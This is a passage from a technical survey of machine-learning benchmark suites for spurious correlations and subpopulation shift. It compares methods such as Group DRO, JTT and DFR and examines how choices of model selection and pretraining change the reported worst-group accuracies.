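The low K of NICO++ is not clear evidence against a spurious correlation either. Reweighting has no effect on the missing pairs, and it can give enormous weight to each image in a pair with very few training images. If a pair had 76 images in total, only one would be a training image, and its weight would be 62,657, compared with 77 for each image in the largest group.

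## The benchmark suites and the methods they compare

A benchmark suite combines several datasets with shared code, so people can train many methods under similar conditions and compare the scores. Suites for subpopulation shift mostly compare the same few families of methods. One practical difference between these families is how many group labels they need.

### The families of methods

| Family | Methods | Labels needed besides the class |
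|---|---|---|
| Reweighting and resampling | ReWeight, ReSample, group balancing | Group of every training example; otherwise they can only balance classes |
| Worst-group training | Group DRO | Group of every training example |
| Groups inferred from errors | JTT, LfF | None for training, but usually groups for the validation data |
| Mixing of examples | Mixup, LISA | Mixup: none. LISA: attribute of every training example |
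| Invariant features | IRM, CORAL, MMD | Environment of every training example |
| Classifier retraining | DFR, CRT | DFR: groups for a smaller held-out set. CRT: none |

*Reweighting*, also used to calculate K, gives examples from small groups more weight in the loss. *Resampling* draws examples from small groups more often, which has the same effect on average. On Waterbirds, full reweighting makes one waterbird on land count as much as 62 landbirds on land. A softer version takes the square root of the weights, which reduces the ratio to about 8.

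Group DRO changes the weights during training. Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, the paper behind the suite SpuCo, describe a loop with these steps:

1. Draw a batch with equal numbers of examples from each group.
2. Measure the average loss of each group.
3. Raise the weights of the groups with high loss.
4. Update the network to reduce the weighted sum of the group losses, then start again.

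In the original algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues, the third step multiplies each group's weight by e^(step size × loss) and rescales the weights so they add up to 1. Suppose three groups each have a loss of 0.1, the fourth has a loss of 2, and the step size is 0.01. If the losses stayed the same for 100 steps, the fourth group's share of the weight would rise from 25% to about 69%.

These weights depend on the *training* loss. When a network memorizes its training data, every group's loss falls close to zero, and the method can no longer use the loss to identify which group is doing poorly. Group DRO therefore needs a strong penalty on the size of the network's parameters and, according to Joshi and colleagues, a very small learning rate.

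JTT, short for "Just Train Twice", uses a first network's mistakes in place of group labels:

1. Train a network with ERM for a limited number of passes through the data.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a new network with ERM on a dataset that repeats each of those examples several times.

The method assumes that the first network relies on the shortcut, so its mistakes are the examples where the shortcut fails. On Waterbirds, a first network that used only the background would misclassify the 240 images whose background is unusual for their class. Repeating each of them 19 times would make the two backgrounds equally common within each class, but repeating them 100 times would reverse the correlation. If the first network trained for too long, it would make almost no mistakes, and the third step would have almost nothing to repeat. The number of repeats and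 the first network's training time therefore both need tuning, usually on validation data with group labels.

LfF ("Learning from Failure") trains two networks at once. The first is meant to learn the shortcut, and the second is trained with more weight on the examples where the first does badly.

Mixup trains on blends of two examples and their labels. LISA chooses which examples to blend, pairing either the same label with different attribute values or the same attribute value with different labels, so it needs attribute labels. In the main comparison by Yang and colleagues, which withholds group labels, Mixup and LISA have identical scores and error bars on all twelve datasets, so they were effectively the same method there.

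The invariant-feature methods need training data from several environments, such as different hospitals. CORAL penalizes network features whose means and covariances differ between environments, while MMD penalizes differences in the features' whole distributions. IRM penalizes features for which the best final classifier differs between environments.

These methods can fail if class proportions differ between environments. Suppose each background in Waterbirds is an environment. Waterbirds make up 85% of the images with water and less than 2% of those with land, so any feature that distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds will also differ between the environments. CORAL's penalty would then push the network to discard the features it needs to classify the birds.

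DFR, or "Deep Feature Reweighting", leaves most of an ordinary network as it is:

1. Train a network with ERM.
2. Freeze every layer except the last.
3. Fit a new last layer on a group-balanced sample of held-out data, with a penalty that favours using few features.
4. Repeat this with other balanced samples and average the results.

The idea is that ERM has already learned the core features, but the last layer gives too much weight to the spurious ones. For two classes, the last layer of a ResNet-50 has about 4,000 weights, compared with more than 20 million in the whole network, so retraining only that layer takes far fewer labelled examples. CRT also retrains the last layer but balances classes instead of groups.

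A method that "needs no group labels" may need none for training but still use them for validation. Joshi and colleagues list JTT among the methods without group labels, although they tune it on validation data that have them. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) is stricter and puts JTT in the same category as DFR because both need group labels for validation. Among its baselines, it counts only ERM, GEORGE and ExMap as unsupervised.

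Even methods that use group labels may struggle when those labels are scarce. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes DFR and Group DRO as already successful when enough examples are annotated, so it tests correction methods on five datasets with small groups and very strong correlations.

### The suites of 2020

The earliest suites in this comparison mostly test performance on new groups or environments. DomainBed, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released in 2020, contains seven existing datasets. Most of them test attribute generalization, where the test data come from an environment missing from training, such as cartoons when the training data are photographs. One dataset, Colored MNIST, tests a spurious correlation instead.

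Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned every method with a random search over its settings. ERM then did about as well on average as methods designed for new environments, according to the summary of their result in *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023). OoD-Bench later found similarly small differences on PACS, one of the DomainBed datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that some of the tasks were ill-posed, because photographs may not contain the information a model needs to recognize cartoons.

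WILDS, also from 2020, uses data from real applications to cover both rare groups and new environments. Where a dataset allowed it, Koh and colleagues tuned models on validation data from hospitals, cameras or countries that appeared in neither the training nor the test data. They found that accuracy fell under the shifts, as in their satellite example, and that existing methods did not close the gap. But the suite initially compared only four methods, and Lynch and colleagues point out that it was not designed to include correlations between environment and label.

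BREEDS tests only new subclasses. Santurkar and colleagues built it from ImageNet with WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, so that "poodle" and "Dalmatian" both belong under "dog". They tested standard networks and general-purpose changes to training, not the methods in the table above. They measured a large fall in accuracy, which shows how hard the problem is but not which group-robustness method handles it best.

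### What SubpopBench added

In 2023, Yang and colleagues brought all four types of shift into one suite, SubpopBench. It has twelve datasets: six of ordinary images, two of text and four of medical data. They compared 20 methods and trained more than 10,000 models, trying the same number of randomly chosen settings for each method.

| Category | Methods in SubpopBench |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | ERM |
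| Subgroup robustness | Group DRO, CVaRDRO, LfF, JTT, LISA, DFR |
| Data augmentation | Mixup |
| Invariant features | IRM, CORAL, MMD |
| Imbalanced learning | ReSample, ReWeight, SqrtReWeight, Focal, CBLoss, LDAM, BSoftmax, CRT, ReWeightCRT |

CVaRDRO resembles Group DRO but minimizes the loss on the worst fraction of individual examples, so it needs no groups. Nine of the 20 methods come from research on rare classes, which earlier suites had largely ignored. The main comparison, which uses no group labels, omits IRM, CORAL and MMD.

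The code also supports 11 pretrained image networks and five language models, so users can check whether a result depends on the network. Yang and colleagues' project page lists 13 datasets, one more than the paper.

### Suites for spurious correlations

Three later suites focus on spurious correlations and make them harder in different ways. SpuCo, from 2023, is a software package that implements common methods and includes two new image datasets. To find out how much of a method's success on Waterbirds comes from pretraining on ImageNet, Joshi and colleagues used each method to train both pretrained and randomly initialized networks. They tuned each method's settings on validation data with group labels.

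The new dataset SpuCoAnimals has 42,000 training photographs in four classes: landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs. The birds have land or water behind them, and the dogs are indoors or outdoors. In each class, the usual background is 20 times as common as the unusual one. The table shows worst-group accuracy, with ranges for methods tested in several versions.

| Method | Waterbirds, pretrained | Waterbirds, from scratch | SpuCoAnimals, from scratch |
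|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 65.7–80.1% | 10.3–23.5% | 9.5% |
| JTT | 83.1% | 15.7% | 11.8% |
| Spare | 91.6% | 50.6% | 31.2% |
| Group DRO | 85.7% | 50.7% | 36.7% |
| Group balancing | 87.5–88.1% | 50.6–50.8% | 41.1–49.1% |
| DFR | 90.6% | 50.8% | 42.6% |

Spare infers groups by clustering a network's outputs early in training, when those outputs mostly reflect the shortcut. Group balancing fills every batch with equal numbers of examples from each group.

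Without pretraining, no method in the table did noticeably better on Waterbirds than random guessing, which would score about 50% on every group. The dataset is too small for a network to learn to recognize waterbirds from it alone, so a high score partly reflects what the network learned in pretraining. Weak ERM baselines can also exaggerate a method's advantage. Joshi and colleagues attribute the low ERM scores in earlier papers to a lack of data augmentation and early stopping, and their best ERM model came within about 3 points of JTT.

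Group balancing also beat Group DRO, although Group DRO can adapt its weights. Joshi and colleagues explain that both methods show the network the same few minority images repeatedly, so its training loss on them becomes very low. Group DRO then raises the weights of the majority groups because their loss is now higher, and the network learns the shortcut after all.

SpuCoMNIST lets experimenters change the size of a coloured patch behind each handwritten digit without changing the group sizes. In each class, 99.5% of the images have that class's usual colour. ERM's worst-group accuracy was 0.0% with a large patch and 97.0% with a small one.

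Getting 0.1% of the class labels wrong also reduced Group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 74.8% to 56.9%, while JTT and group balancing each lost about 12 points. A mislabelled digit keeps its original colour, so it usually falls into a rare group of another class. If the errors and the unusual colours are evenly spread, about one in six images in each rare group would be mislabelled.

Every group in SpuCo has some training examples, but in Spawrious, also from 2023, some groups have none. Spawrious contains 152,064 images of four dog breeds in six settings, such as jungle and snow. Lynch and colleagues generated the images with Stable Diffusion, a model that turns text into images, and used a captioning model to filter out pictures without a dog.

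In the *one-to-one* tests, each breed has its own usual background in 97% of the images in one training environment and 87% in the other. The remaining images share a single background. In the *many-to-many* tests, bulldogs and dachshunds share one set of backgrounds, Labradors and corgis share another, and the two pairs swap sets in the test data. Across the whole training set, a background therefore narrows the choice to two breeds. In both kinds of test, no combination of breed and background in the test data appears in training. Spawrious thus tests spurious correlation and the missing-pair form of attribute generalization together.

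Lynch and colleagues ran 20 random trials with ERM to choose a learning rate and weight decay, then ran ten trials for each of the other methods to choose its own settings. They chose settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. Every method scored 98% to 99% on data from those environments, so this criterion could barely separate good settings from bad ones.

The methods nevertheless differed on the test data. With a ResNet-50, CORAL averaged 77.5% over the six tests and ERM averaged 70.2%. No method reached 70% on the hardest many-to-many test. The ranking partly depended on the network. MMD-AAE, a relative of MMD, was the best method with the smaller ResNet-18, at 71.9%, but almost tied with ERM for last place with the ResNet-50.

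CORAL may have done well because all breeds are equally common in both environments, so it can match the environments' features without discarding what distinguishes the breeds. Lynch and colleagues also chose the difficulty levels based on ERM's accuracy, which may exaggerate ERM's disadvantage on the hard tests. That choice cannot explain the whole gap, since CORAL also led by 12 points on the easy one-to-one test.

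A third complication is that a dataset can contain several shortcuts at once. *VB-Mitigator* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025) presents a suite of 12 methods and seven image datasets, and reports results for four of the datasets. In one of these four, UrbanCars, both the scenery and an object near the car match the type of car in 95% of the training images.

| Method | Attribute labels for training | CelebA | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
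|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI | Yes | 84.9% | 91.6% | 86.1% |
| BAdd | Yes | 89.0% | 94.0% | 84.6% |
| MAVias | No | 84.9% | 95.9% | 80.8% |
| JTT | No | 74.7% | 90.9% | 72.5% |
| LfF | No | 58.6% | 94.4% | 46.9% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 48.9% | 66.4% | 20.0% |

These are worst-group accuracies, and this version of CelebA has a 90% correlation. DI gives each attribute value its own final classifier. BAdd gives the network features of the shortcut during training, so that it is less likely to learn them itself. MAVias uses other AI models to describe each image in words, identifies descriptions irrelevant to the class, and trains the network to rely less on them.

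Sarridis and colleagues conclude that methods that use attribute labels generally do better, and that Group DRO fails on UrbanCars because it was made for a single shortcut. Their choice of settings is a more likely explanation, because Group DRO also scored only 66.4% in their tests on Waterbirds, which has one shortcut, while Joshi and colleagues measured 85.7%. Sarridis and colleagues took each method's own settings from its original paper instead of searching for the best ones, and they trained Group DRO with a weak penalty on the network's parameters, although it needs a strong one. For JTT, they used a penalty 10,000 times as large.

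They also give no scores for ERM. Four methods that work quite differently (EnD, LfF, SD and Debian) all scored between 94.1% and 94.7% on Waterbirds and below 60% on CelebA. These scores may be close to what ERM would achieve in this set-up.

VB-Mitigator also includes ImageNet-9, which has no shortcut labels. MAVias's score fell from 96.9% on the original images to 88.3% on test images with each object on a background from a different class. LfF's score fell further, from 94.3% to 78.7%.

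### Continuous labels and gaps in the training data

These suites all test models that predict categories, but many models predict numbers, such as a person's age. In *Shortcut to Nowhere*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) call the corresponding problem *deep spurious regression*. In this problem, an attribute is associated with a continuous target in the training data, but the test data cover the full range of targets as evenly as possible for every attribute value. Yuzhe Yang, first author of the SubpopBench paper, is a coauthor.

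Continuous targets have no natural groups, so Xu and colleagues divide the range into bins and treat each combination of bin and attribute value as a group. Some groups have no training examples. This is less of a problem than a missing group in classification, because a model trained on people aged 60 and 70 has some basis for recognizing a 65-year-old.

Xu and colleagues demonstrated the difference with handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. They built a classification task (name the digit) and a regression task (estimate the angle of a rotated 2) with the same association between colour and target. The classifier either succeeded or failed almost completely on unusual combinations of colour and digit. The regression error grew gradually as the angle moved away from the usual range for that colour.

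Their two methods use this continuity to set the training weights. For each group, they replace the number of examples, n, with a smoothed count:

ñ(bin, a) = sum over attribute values a′ of K(a, a′) × n(bin, a′)

K(a, a′) measures how similar two attribute values are, and its values add up to 1 for each a. It is unrelated to Bell and colleagues' K. Suppose a bin contains 2 examples with one attribute value and 52 with another, and for the first value K is 0.7 with itself and 0.3 with the other. The first value's smoothed count is then 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 52 = 17. Weighting its two examples by 1/17 instead of 1/2 prevents them from dominating training. A second factor in the weight smooths over neighbouring target values. L-MDS calculates attribute similarity from the attribute values' target distributions, and F-MDS calculates it from the network's features.

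The benchmark has four datasets. The table gives the average absolute error, so lower is better. "Dense" groups have more than 100 training examples, and "empty" groups have none.

| Dataset | Target and attribute | ERM, all | ERM, dense | ERM, empty | L-MDS, all | L-MDS, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | Age in years; race | 7.39 | 4.34 | 9.83 | 7.30 | 9.79 |
| SkyFinder | Temperature; camera | 3.68 | 2.27 | 5.22 | 3.54 | 4.78 |
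| PovertyMap | Poverty index; country | 0.504 | 0.256 | 0.744 | 0.486 | 0.720 |
| CodeNet | Run time in milliseconds; programming language | 268.7 | 165.4 | – | 243.4 | – |

ERM's error was more than twice as large in empty groups as in dense ones. But in the test with rotated digits, some regions with little data had low error, which agrees with Alloula and colleagues' finding that a subgroup's share often matters little.

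L-MDS had the best average rank over all datasets and measures, at 3.55, compared with 5.68 for Group DRO and 6.41 for ERM. The improvements were modest, from about 1% on UTKFace to 9% on CodeNet, and another method, RnC, did better on SkyFinder. Ordinary reweighting increased the error on UTKFace from 7.39 to 8.42 years. Both new methods need training data with attribute labels, and they can make predictions slightly worse where data are plentiful.

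Any gain in an empty group must come from what the network learns from neighbouring groups. On UTKFace, the average error in the worst empty group was 73.6 years with ERM and 76.3 with L-MDS.

### The gaps in each suite

In the table below, "no" means a suite has no dataset chosen or built mainly to test that type of shift. Its datasets may still contain some of that shift, as Waterbirds contains class imbalance. Attribute generalization has two columns, one for each of its cases.

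| Suite | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Unseen attribute value | Unseen pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainBed | One dataset | **No** | **No** | Yes | **No** |
| WILDS | **No** | Yes | **No** | Yes | **No** |
| BREEDS | **No** | **No** | **No** | Yes, as new subclasses | **No** |
| SubpopBench | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as new subclasses | Yes |
| SpuCo | Yes | **No** | **No** | **No** | **No** |
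| Spawrious | Yes | **No** | **No** | **No** | Yes |
| VB-Mitigator | Yes | **No** | **No** | **No** | Partly, in ImageNet-9 |
| Deep spurious regression | Yes | **No** | **No** | **No** | Yes, as empty bins |

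## Choices in the test procedure that change the scores

In the SubpopBench results, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA is 89.0% in one table and 68.3% in another. The two tables differ in which group labels were available and how Yang and colleagues chose the final model.

### Which group labels are available

They ran their comparison in three settings:

| Group labels available in | Score that decides which model to keep |
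|---|---|
| Training and validation data | Worst-group accuracy on the *test* data |
| Validation data only | Worst-group accuracy on the validation data |
| Neither | Worst-class accuracy on the validation data |

Their main results come from the last setting, which they consider the hardest and the most realistic.

When the training data has no group labels, the group methods treat each class as a group. On Waterbirds, reweighting then gives every waterbird the same weight, whatever its background. Only 5% of the training waterbirds appear against land, so those images get 2.5% of the total weight instead of the 25% they would get as one of four groups.

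The next table shows worst-group accuracy in each setting.

| Method | Waterbirds: both | Validation only | Neither | CelebA: both | Validation only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% | 62.6% | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| Mixup | 78.2% | 78.2% | 77.5% | 57.8% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| LISA | 88.7% | 78.2% | 77.5% | 86.5% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| Group DRO | 78.6% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 89.0% | 78.5% | 68.3% |
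| ReWeight | 86.9% | 72.5% | 71.9% | 89.7% | 81.5% | 69.6% |
| CRT | 79.7% | 76.3% | 76.3% | 87.2% | 70.4% | 69.6% |
| DFR | 91.0% | 89.0% | 89.0% | 90.4% | 86.3% | 73.7% |

LISA is effectively Mixup when it has no attribute labels, so a comparison without them doesn't test the idea that distinguishes the two methods. When the labels are available, LISA scores 10 points higher than Mixup on Waterbirds and almost 29 points higher on CelebA.

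The first setting also has an advantage unrelated to training labels, because it picks models by their test scores. Yang and colleagues do this deliberately, to find the best performance each method can reach. ImageNetBG has no attribute labels, so the selection rule must account for the 4.2-point difference between ERM's score of 81.0% in the first setting and 76.8% in the other two. The selection rule probably also explains some of Group DRO's apparent gain from training labels on CelebA.

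Validation labels matter much more on some datasets than others. Across the 17 methods tested both with and without them, removing the labels lowers scores by an average of 0.1 points on Waterbirds and 5.7 on CelebA. Yang and colleagues report an average drop of less than 2 points over all datasets. Because of such differences, it helps when a paper reports results both with and without the labels, as *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) does for four datasets.

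### How the final model is chosen

For each method, Yang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of hyperparameters, chose the one that did best on the validation data, and used it to retrain the model with three random seeds. The published score is the average of those three runs.

Giving every method the same number of trials, 16, favours methods with few settings. On images, ERM has two settings to search, the learning rate and the batch size. JTT has two more: how long the first network trains, and how much extra weight its mistakes get. Suppose a method works well only if every setting falls in the best third of its range. Then 16 trials have an 85% chance of finding a good combination if there are two settings, but only an 18% chance if there are four.

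The search also left out the penalty on the size of the network's parameters, and Group DRO needs a strong penalty. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) did tune it in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, even for ERM. Leaving it out of the search may be one reason why Group DRO, even with group labels, reaches only 78.6% on Waterbirds in SubpopBench, compared with 85.7% in SpuCo.

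Researchers also have to decide when to stop training. Yang and colleagues compared 14 rules for making this choice without group labels. For each trained model, they used each rule to pick a stopping point from the validation scores, then measured how far the worst-group test accuracy at that point fell below the best at any stopping point. The table shows the average shortfall in percentage points for two of the rules.

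| Dataset | Label entropy | Stop at highest worst-class accuracy | Stop at highest overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.47 | 0.4 | 30.9 |
| MIMICNotes | 0.45 | 0.1 | 19.9 |
| CelebA | 0.61 | 5.0 | 18.6 |
| CivilComments | 0.67 | 3.2 | 13.7 |
| CXRMultisite | 0.12 | 6.9 | 8.2 |
| Waterbirds | 0.78 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| NICO++ | 0.98 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.97 | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| Living17 | 1.00 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
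| MultiNLI | 0.99 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| MetaShift | 0.99 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| ImageNetBG | 1.00 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| **Average** | | **2.4** | **10.2** |

On average, the best rule was to stop at the highest worst-class accuracy, and the worst was to stop at the lowest calibration error, which lost 17.9 points. The loss varied widely between models. On CelebA, using worst-class accuracy lost a mean of 5.0 points, with a standard deviation of 6.3.

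Selecting models by overall accuracy lowers worst-group accuracy most when the classes are unequal, because a model can score well by favouring the common class. On the six datasets with nearly equal classes, the last six in the table, the average loss is 3.9 points when selecting by overall accuracy and 2.0 when selecting by worst-class accuracy. On the other datasets, excluding CXRMultisite, the losses are 18.1 and 1.9. CXRMultisite is excluded because most models classify almost no one in its worst group correctly, which leaves less accuracy to lose.

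This pattern suggests that worst-class accuracy is a good rule mainly because it corrects for class imbalance. It could fail badly on a dataset with equal classes and a strong shortcut that also works in the validation data, because it doesn't detect the shortcut. SubpopBench has no clear example of such a dataset, so the average loss of 2.4 points may not apply there.

Yang and colleagues contrast their results with a drop of more than 20 points in earlier work that selected models by average validation accuracy. They credit this figure to Idrissi and colleagues in the main text and to a different paper in the appendix. Idrissi and colleagues did find that every method they tested got worse under this rule. Yang and colleagues' average drop of 10.2 points is compatible with the larger figure because it includes several datasets where the rule hardly matters, and it covers only the choice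 of stopping point, whereas a poor rule can also lead to poor hyperparameters. On CheXpert, the choice of stopping point alone lowers the score by 30.9 points.

### Why DFR does so well on Waterbirds without group labels

DFR scores 89.0% on Waterbirds when no group labels are available, 11.5 points more than the next best method. This is surprising because DFR can then balance only the classes, as CRT does, and CRT scores only 76.3%.

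CRT refits the last layer on training images, while DFR refits it on validation images. The most likely explanation for DFR's score is that the Waterbirds validation images, like the test images, show each kind of bird equally often on land and on water. If the validation set has the same proportions as the test set, its 1,199 images would include about 133 waterbirds on land and 133 on water. Balancing the two classes would then also balance all four groups, so DFR would need no group labels beyond those already used to make the split.

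The other datasets support this explanation. Yang and colleagues split MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert at random, so the validation data have roughly the same group proportions as the training data. DFR is 1.0 point behind CRT on MIMIC-CXR and 1.2 points ahead on CheXpert. If refitting on unfamiliar images were enough by itself, DFR should have a clear lead on both datasets too.

A balanced validation split would also explain why group labels in the validation set help so little on Waterbirds, because even without those labels, a model that uses only the background can be detected from its worst-class accuracy on such a split.

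This evidence is indirect, and DFR's penalty on using many features might also help more on Waterbirds than elsewhere. Running DFR on held-out images with the same proportions as the training data would settle the question. Until someone does, people whose validation data share the training data's bias should not expect a gain like the one on Waterbirds. CelebA may be a better guide, since DFR without group labels scores 73.7% there, about 4 points more than CRT.

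### What worst-group accuracy leaves out

When groups combine a label and an attribute, every example in a group has the same correct label. Group accuracy is therefore a kind of *recall*, the share of examples with a given label that the model labels correctly. It doesn't measure *precision*, the share of the model's predictions of that label that are correct.

Yang and colleagues compared worst-group accuracy with other scores across their models. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on each class, rises with it. Worst-case precision, the lowest precision on any label, tends to fall. Calibration also tends to get worse, meaning that the model's stated confidence matches its actual accuracy less closely. (The paper describes calibration error as falling when worst-group accuracy rises, which would be an improvement, but its detailed results for CheXpert and CelebA mostly show the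 error rising.)

The table compares ERM with reweighting by group. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so it doesn't depend on the classification threshold.

| Dataset and method | Worst-group accuracy | Worst-case precision | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, ERM | 50.2% | 37.6% | 8.6 | 84.8 |
| CheXpert, ReWeight | 75.7% | 28.2% | 20.9 | 86.3 |
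| CelebA, ERM | 62.6% | 76.4% | 3.3 | 98.4 |
| CelebA, ReWeight | 89.7% | 63.2% | 7.9 | 98.0 |
| Waterbirds, ERM | 69.1% | 60.7% | 12.9 | 91.0 |
| Waterbirds, ReWeight | 86.9% | 77.5% | 7.0 | 95.8 |

For the chest X-rays in CheXpert, the published accuracies imply roughly the following results for 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the rarer label:

| | ERM | ReWeight |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who get the rarer label | 141 | 271 |
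| Correctly | 55 | 79 |
| Wrongly | 86 | 192 |

Reweighting finds 24 more of the 100 patients but gives 106 more people the wrong label. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the label means. In CheXpert the rarer label is probably "no illness", since hospitals mostly X-ray people they suspect are ill. If so, the reweighted model wrongly clears 192 ill patients instead of 86, and a hospital that used it to decide who can go home would be worse off, even though worst-group accuracy rose by 25 points. If the rarer label were a dangerous disease, reweighting would detect 24 more cases and raise 106 more false alarms, and a hospital with enough radiologists to check the alarms might welcome that.

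Waterbirds is a counterexample to Yang and colleagues' claim that this trade-off is fundamental. Reweighting improves all four scores there, including AUROC, so the model is better at telling the birds apart. On CheXpert and CelebA, AUROC hardly changes. The reweighted model ranks examples about as well as before, and much of the change in the other scores could come from moving the decision threshold. Anyone can do that after training without a new method, and a hospital could choose the threshold according to how harmful each kind of mistake is.

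Some of the calibration error can be corrected for a similar reason. A model trained with equally weighted classes gives probabilities for a population in which the classes are equally common. If the real ratio is 9 to 1, a predicted probability of 50% for the rarer label should be about 10%, which can be obtained by dividing the odds by 9.

Scores in summary tables also need checking against the detailed results. In the setting with all group labels, SubpopBench's summary table gives ERM 28.2% on Living17, but the detailed results list that figure as the average accuracy and 8.7% as the accuracy on the worst class. The table also gives ERM 83.1% on MIMICNotes and 50.1% on CXRMultisite, where the detailed worst-group accuracies are 18.7% and 0.0%. Using the detailed figures for these three datasets lowers ERM's average over all twelve from 62.0% to 50.8% and Group DRO's from 69.6% to 63.9%,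 which widens Group DRO's lead from 7.6 points to 13.

### The pretrained network

Most image models in SubpopBench start from a network pretrained on ImageNet-1K. Yang and colleagues also tried networks pretrained on other data. The table shows worst-group accuracy for the vision transformer ViT-B when no group labels are available. SWAG is a set of Instagram photos with hashtags as labels.

| Pretraining data | Images | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, DFR | CheXpert, ERM | CheXpert, DFR | NICO++, ERM |
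|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 1.2 million | 49.4% | 81.2% | 40.4% | 71.5% | 33.3% |
| ImageNet-21K | 14 million | 69.9% | 88.9% | 47.5% | 71.3% | 50.0% |
| SWAG | 3.6 billion | 82.7% | 88.6% | 52.5% | 71.3% | 50.0% |

Replacing ImageNet-1K pretraining with SWAG raises ERM's score on Waterbirds by 33 points. In the main comparison, which uses a ResNet-50, DFR beats ERM by 20 points. The scores in two papers can therefore differ more because of the networks they start from than because of the methods they test.

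The benefit depends on the data. DFR shows no benefit on chest X-rays, perhaps because a network learns little about lungs from Instagram photos. The gains on NICO++ are hard to interpret because its smallest test groups probably contain only a few images.

Pretraining on more data doesn't always raise worst-group accuracy. CLIP is a model that learns from pairs of images and captions, and one version was trained on 2.3 billion pairs. When Yang and colleagues trained its image network further on Waterbirds with ERM, worst-group accuracy was 45.2%, lower than with pretraining on the 1.2 million labelled photos of ImageNet-1K. On CheXpert, a ResNet-50 scored 59.2% with ImageNet-1K pretraining but 45.3% with the larger ImageNet-21K. RoBERTa was pretrained on far more text than BERT but scored lower on CivilComments, 61.0% against 65.6%.

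### When the training data are unknown

People often use CLIP and similar models without further training. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with short descriptions of the possible labels. Each of the four types of shift describes the training set, but people who use CLIP this way have no training set whose groups they could count.

*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) gives the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP model on each group in Waterbirds:

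| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbird | 90.5% | 99.1% |

The worst group is again waterbirds on land. The number of training images in each Waterbirds group cannot explain this, because CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images instead. The correlation between bird and background would have to come from those images.

CLIP is more accurate on each kind of bird against its usual background, as one would expect from a spurious correlation. This pattern still rules out some other explanations. If CLIP had merely seen too few land backgrounds, it should be less accurate on both kinds of bird on land, and if it had merely seen too few waterbirds, it should be less accurate on them against both backgrounds. But the four accuracies cannot show whether waterbirds on land were rare in CLIP's training data or absent from it.

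Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, argue that older test sets measure CLIP's robustness poorly because their makers designed them around the shortcuts that ImageNet-trained models use. They built CounterAnimal by grouping photos of each animal by background and choosing two backgrounds on which a CLIP model's accuracy differed greatly. The set covers 45 kinds of animal, according to *SwordBench* (2026), which gives polar bears on grass as an example of an uncommon background. Other CLIP models also lost accuracy on the uncommon backgrounds, while models trained on ImageNet were much less affected. Larger networks and better pretraining data reduced the drop in accuracy.

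The comparison with ImageNet models is somewhat unfair, because a CLIP model's mistakes determined which photos went into the test. Later work also questions whether the background causes the mistakes. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested CLIP models with OCCAM, a method that isolates the animal from its surroundings. For two of the models, the gap between common and uncommon photos stayed at about 10% and 6%, so the background cannot be the whole explanation. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the gap to differences in viewpoint and scale and to confusion between similar animals. If that is right, the animals themselves look different in the two sets of photos, which violates the four types' assumption that the core features stay the same.

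Some of CLIP's mistakes have little to do with group proportions. *From What to How* (2025) found more than 220 failures, some caused by ambiguous words such as "crane" or by writing in the image. CLIP was more robust than simple linear classifiers to spurious correlations but less robust to these other problems.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, extended the search for shortcuts to models that answer questions about images. Nobody can list every possible shortcut in web-scale training data, so they started from mistakes:

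1. They collected 11,225 questions that GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, had answered wrongly.
2. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out 194 mistakes that a misleading feature seemed to explain, such as an umbrella on a sunny day.
3. For each one, they generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it.
4. They kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate with the feature present.

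All 15 models tested scored below random guessing on the 124 original questions. The best model scored 35.0%, while guessing would score 40.7%. On ordinary questions, the models scored 68% to 85%. The low scores are partly due to the test using only questions that GPT-4o had already failed. On the generated images with the misleading feature, scores ranged from 24% to 50%. The models are all from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

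The last filter is also fairly weak. With ten images of each kind, a 30-point gap is a difference of three images. If a model got half of all the images right, a feature with no effect would pass about 13% of the time. With three independent models, the feature would pass on at least one about 34% of the time. Of the candidates, 64% passed, so chance cannot explain the whole set, but some of the 124 cases may not be real shortcuts.

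The wording of the question also affects these scores. When Yang, Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to look for misleading features before answering, its accuracy on the original questions rose from 16% to 42%. Anyone who can query a model can change the prompt, without the access needed to weight examples or refit a layer.

For models like these, the four types are possible explanations for errors already found. Changing only the background of a picture can show that a model relies on it, but explaining why requires the training data. The types keep their exact meaning for data used in further training, though even there the label can mislead. NICO++ counts as a test of attribute generalization, but a network pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram photos has probably already seen many of the object-context pairs missing from the NICO++ training set.

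## Whether methods help against every type of shift

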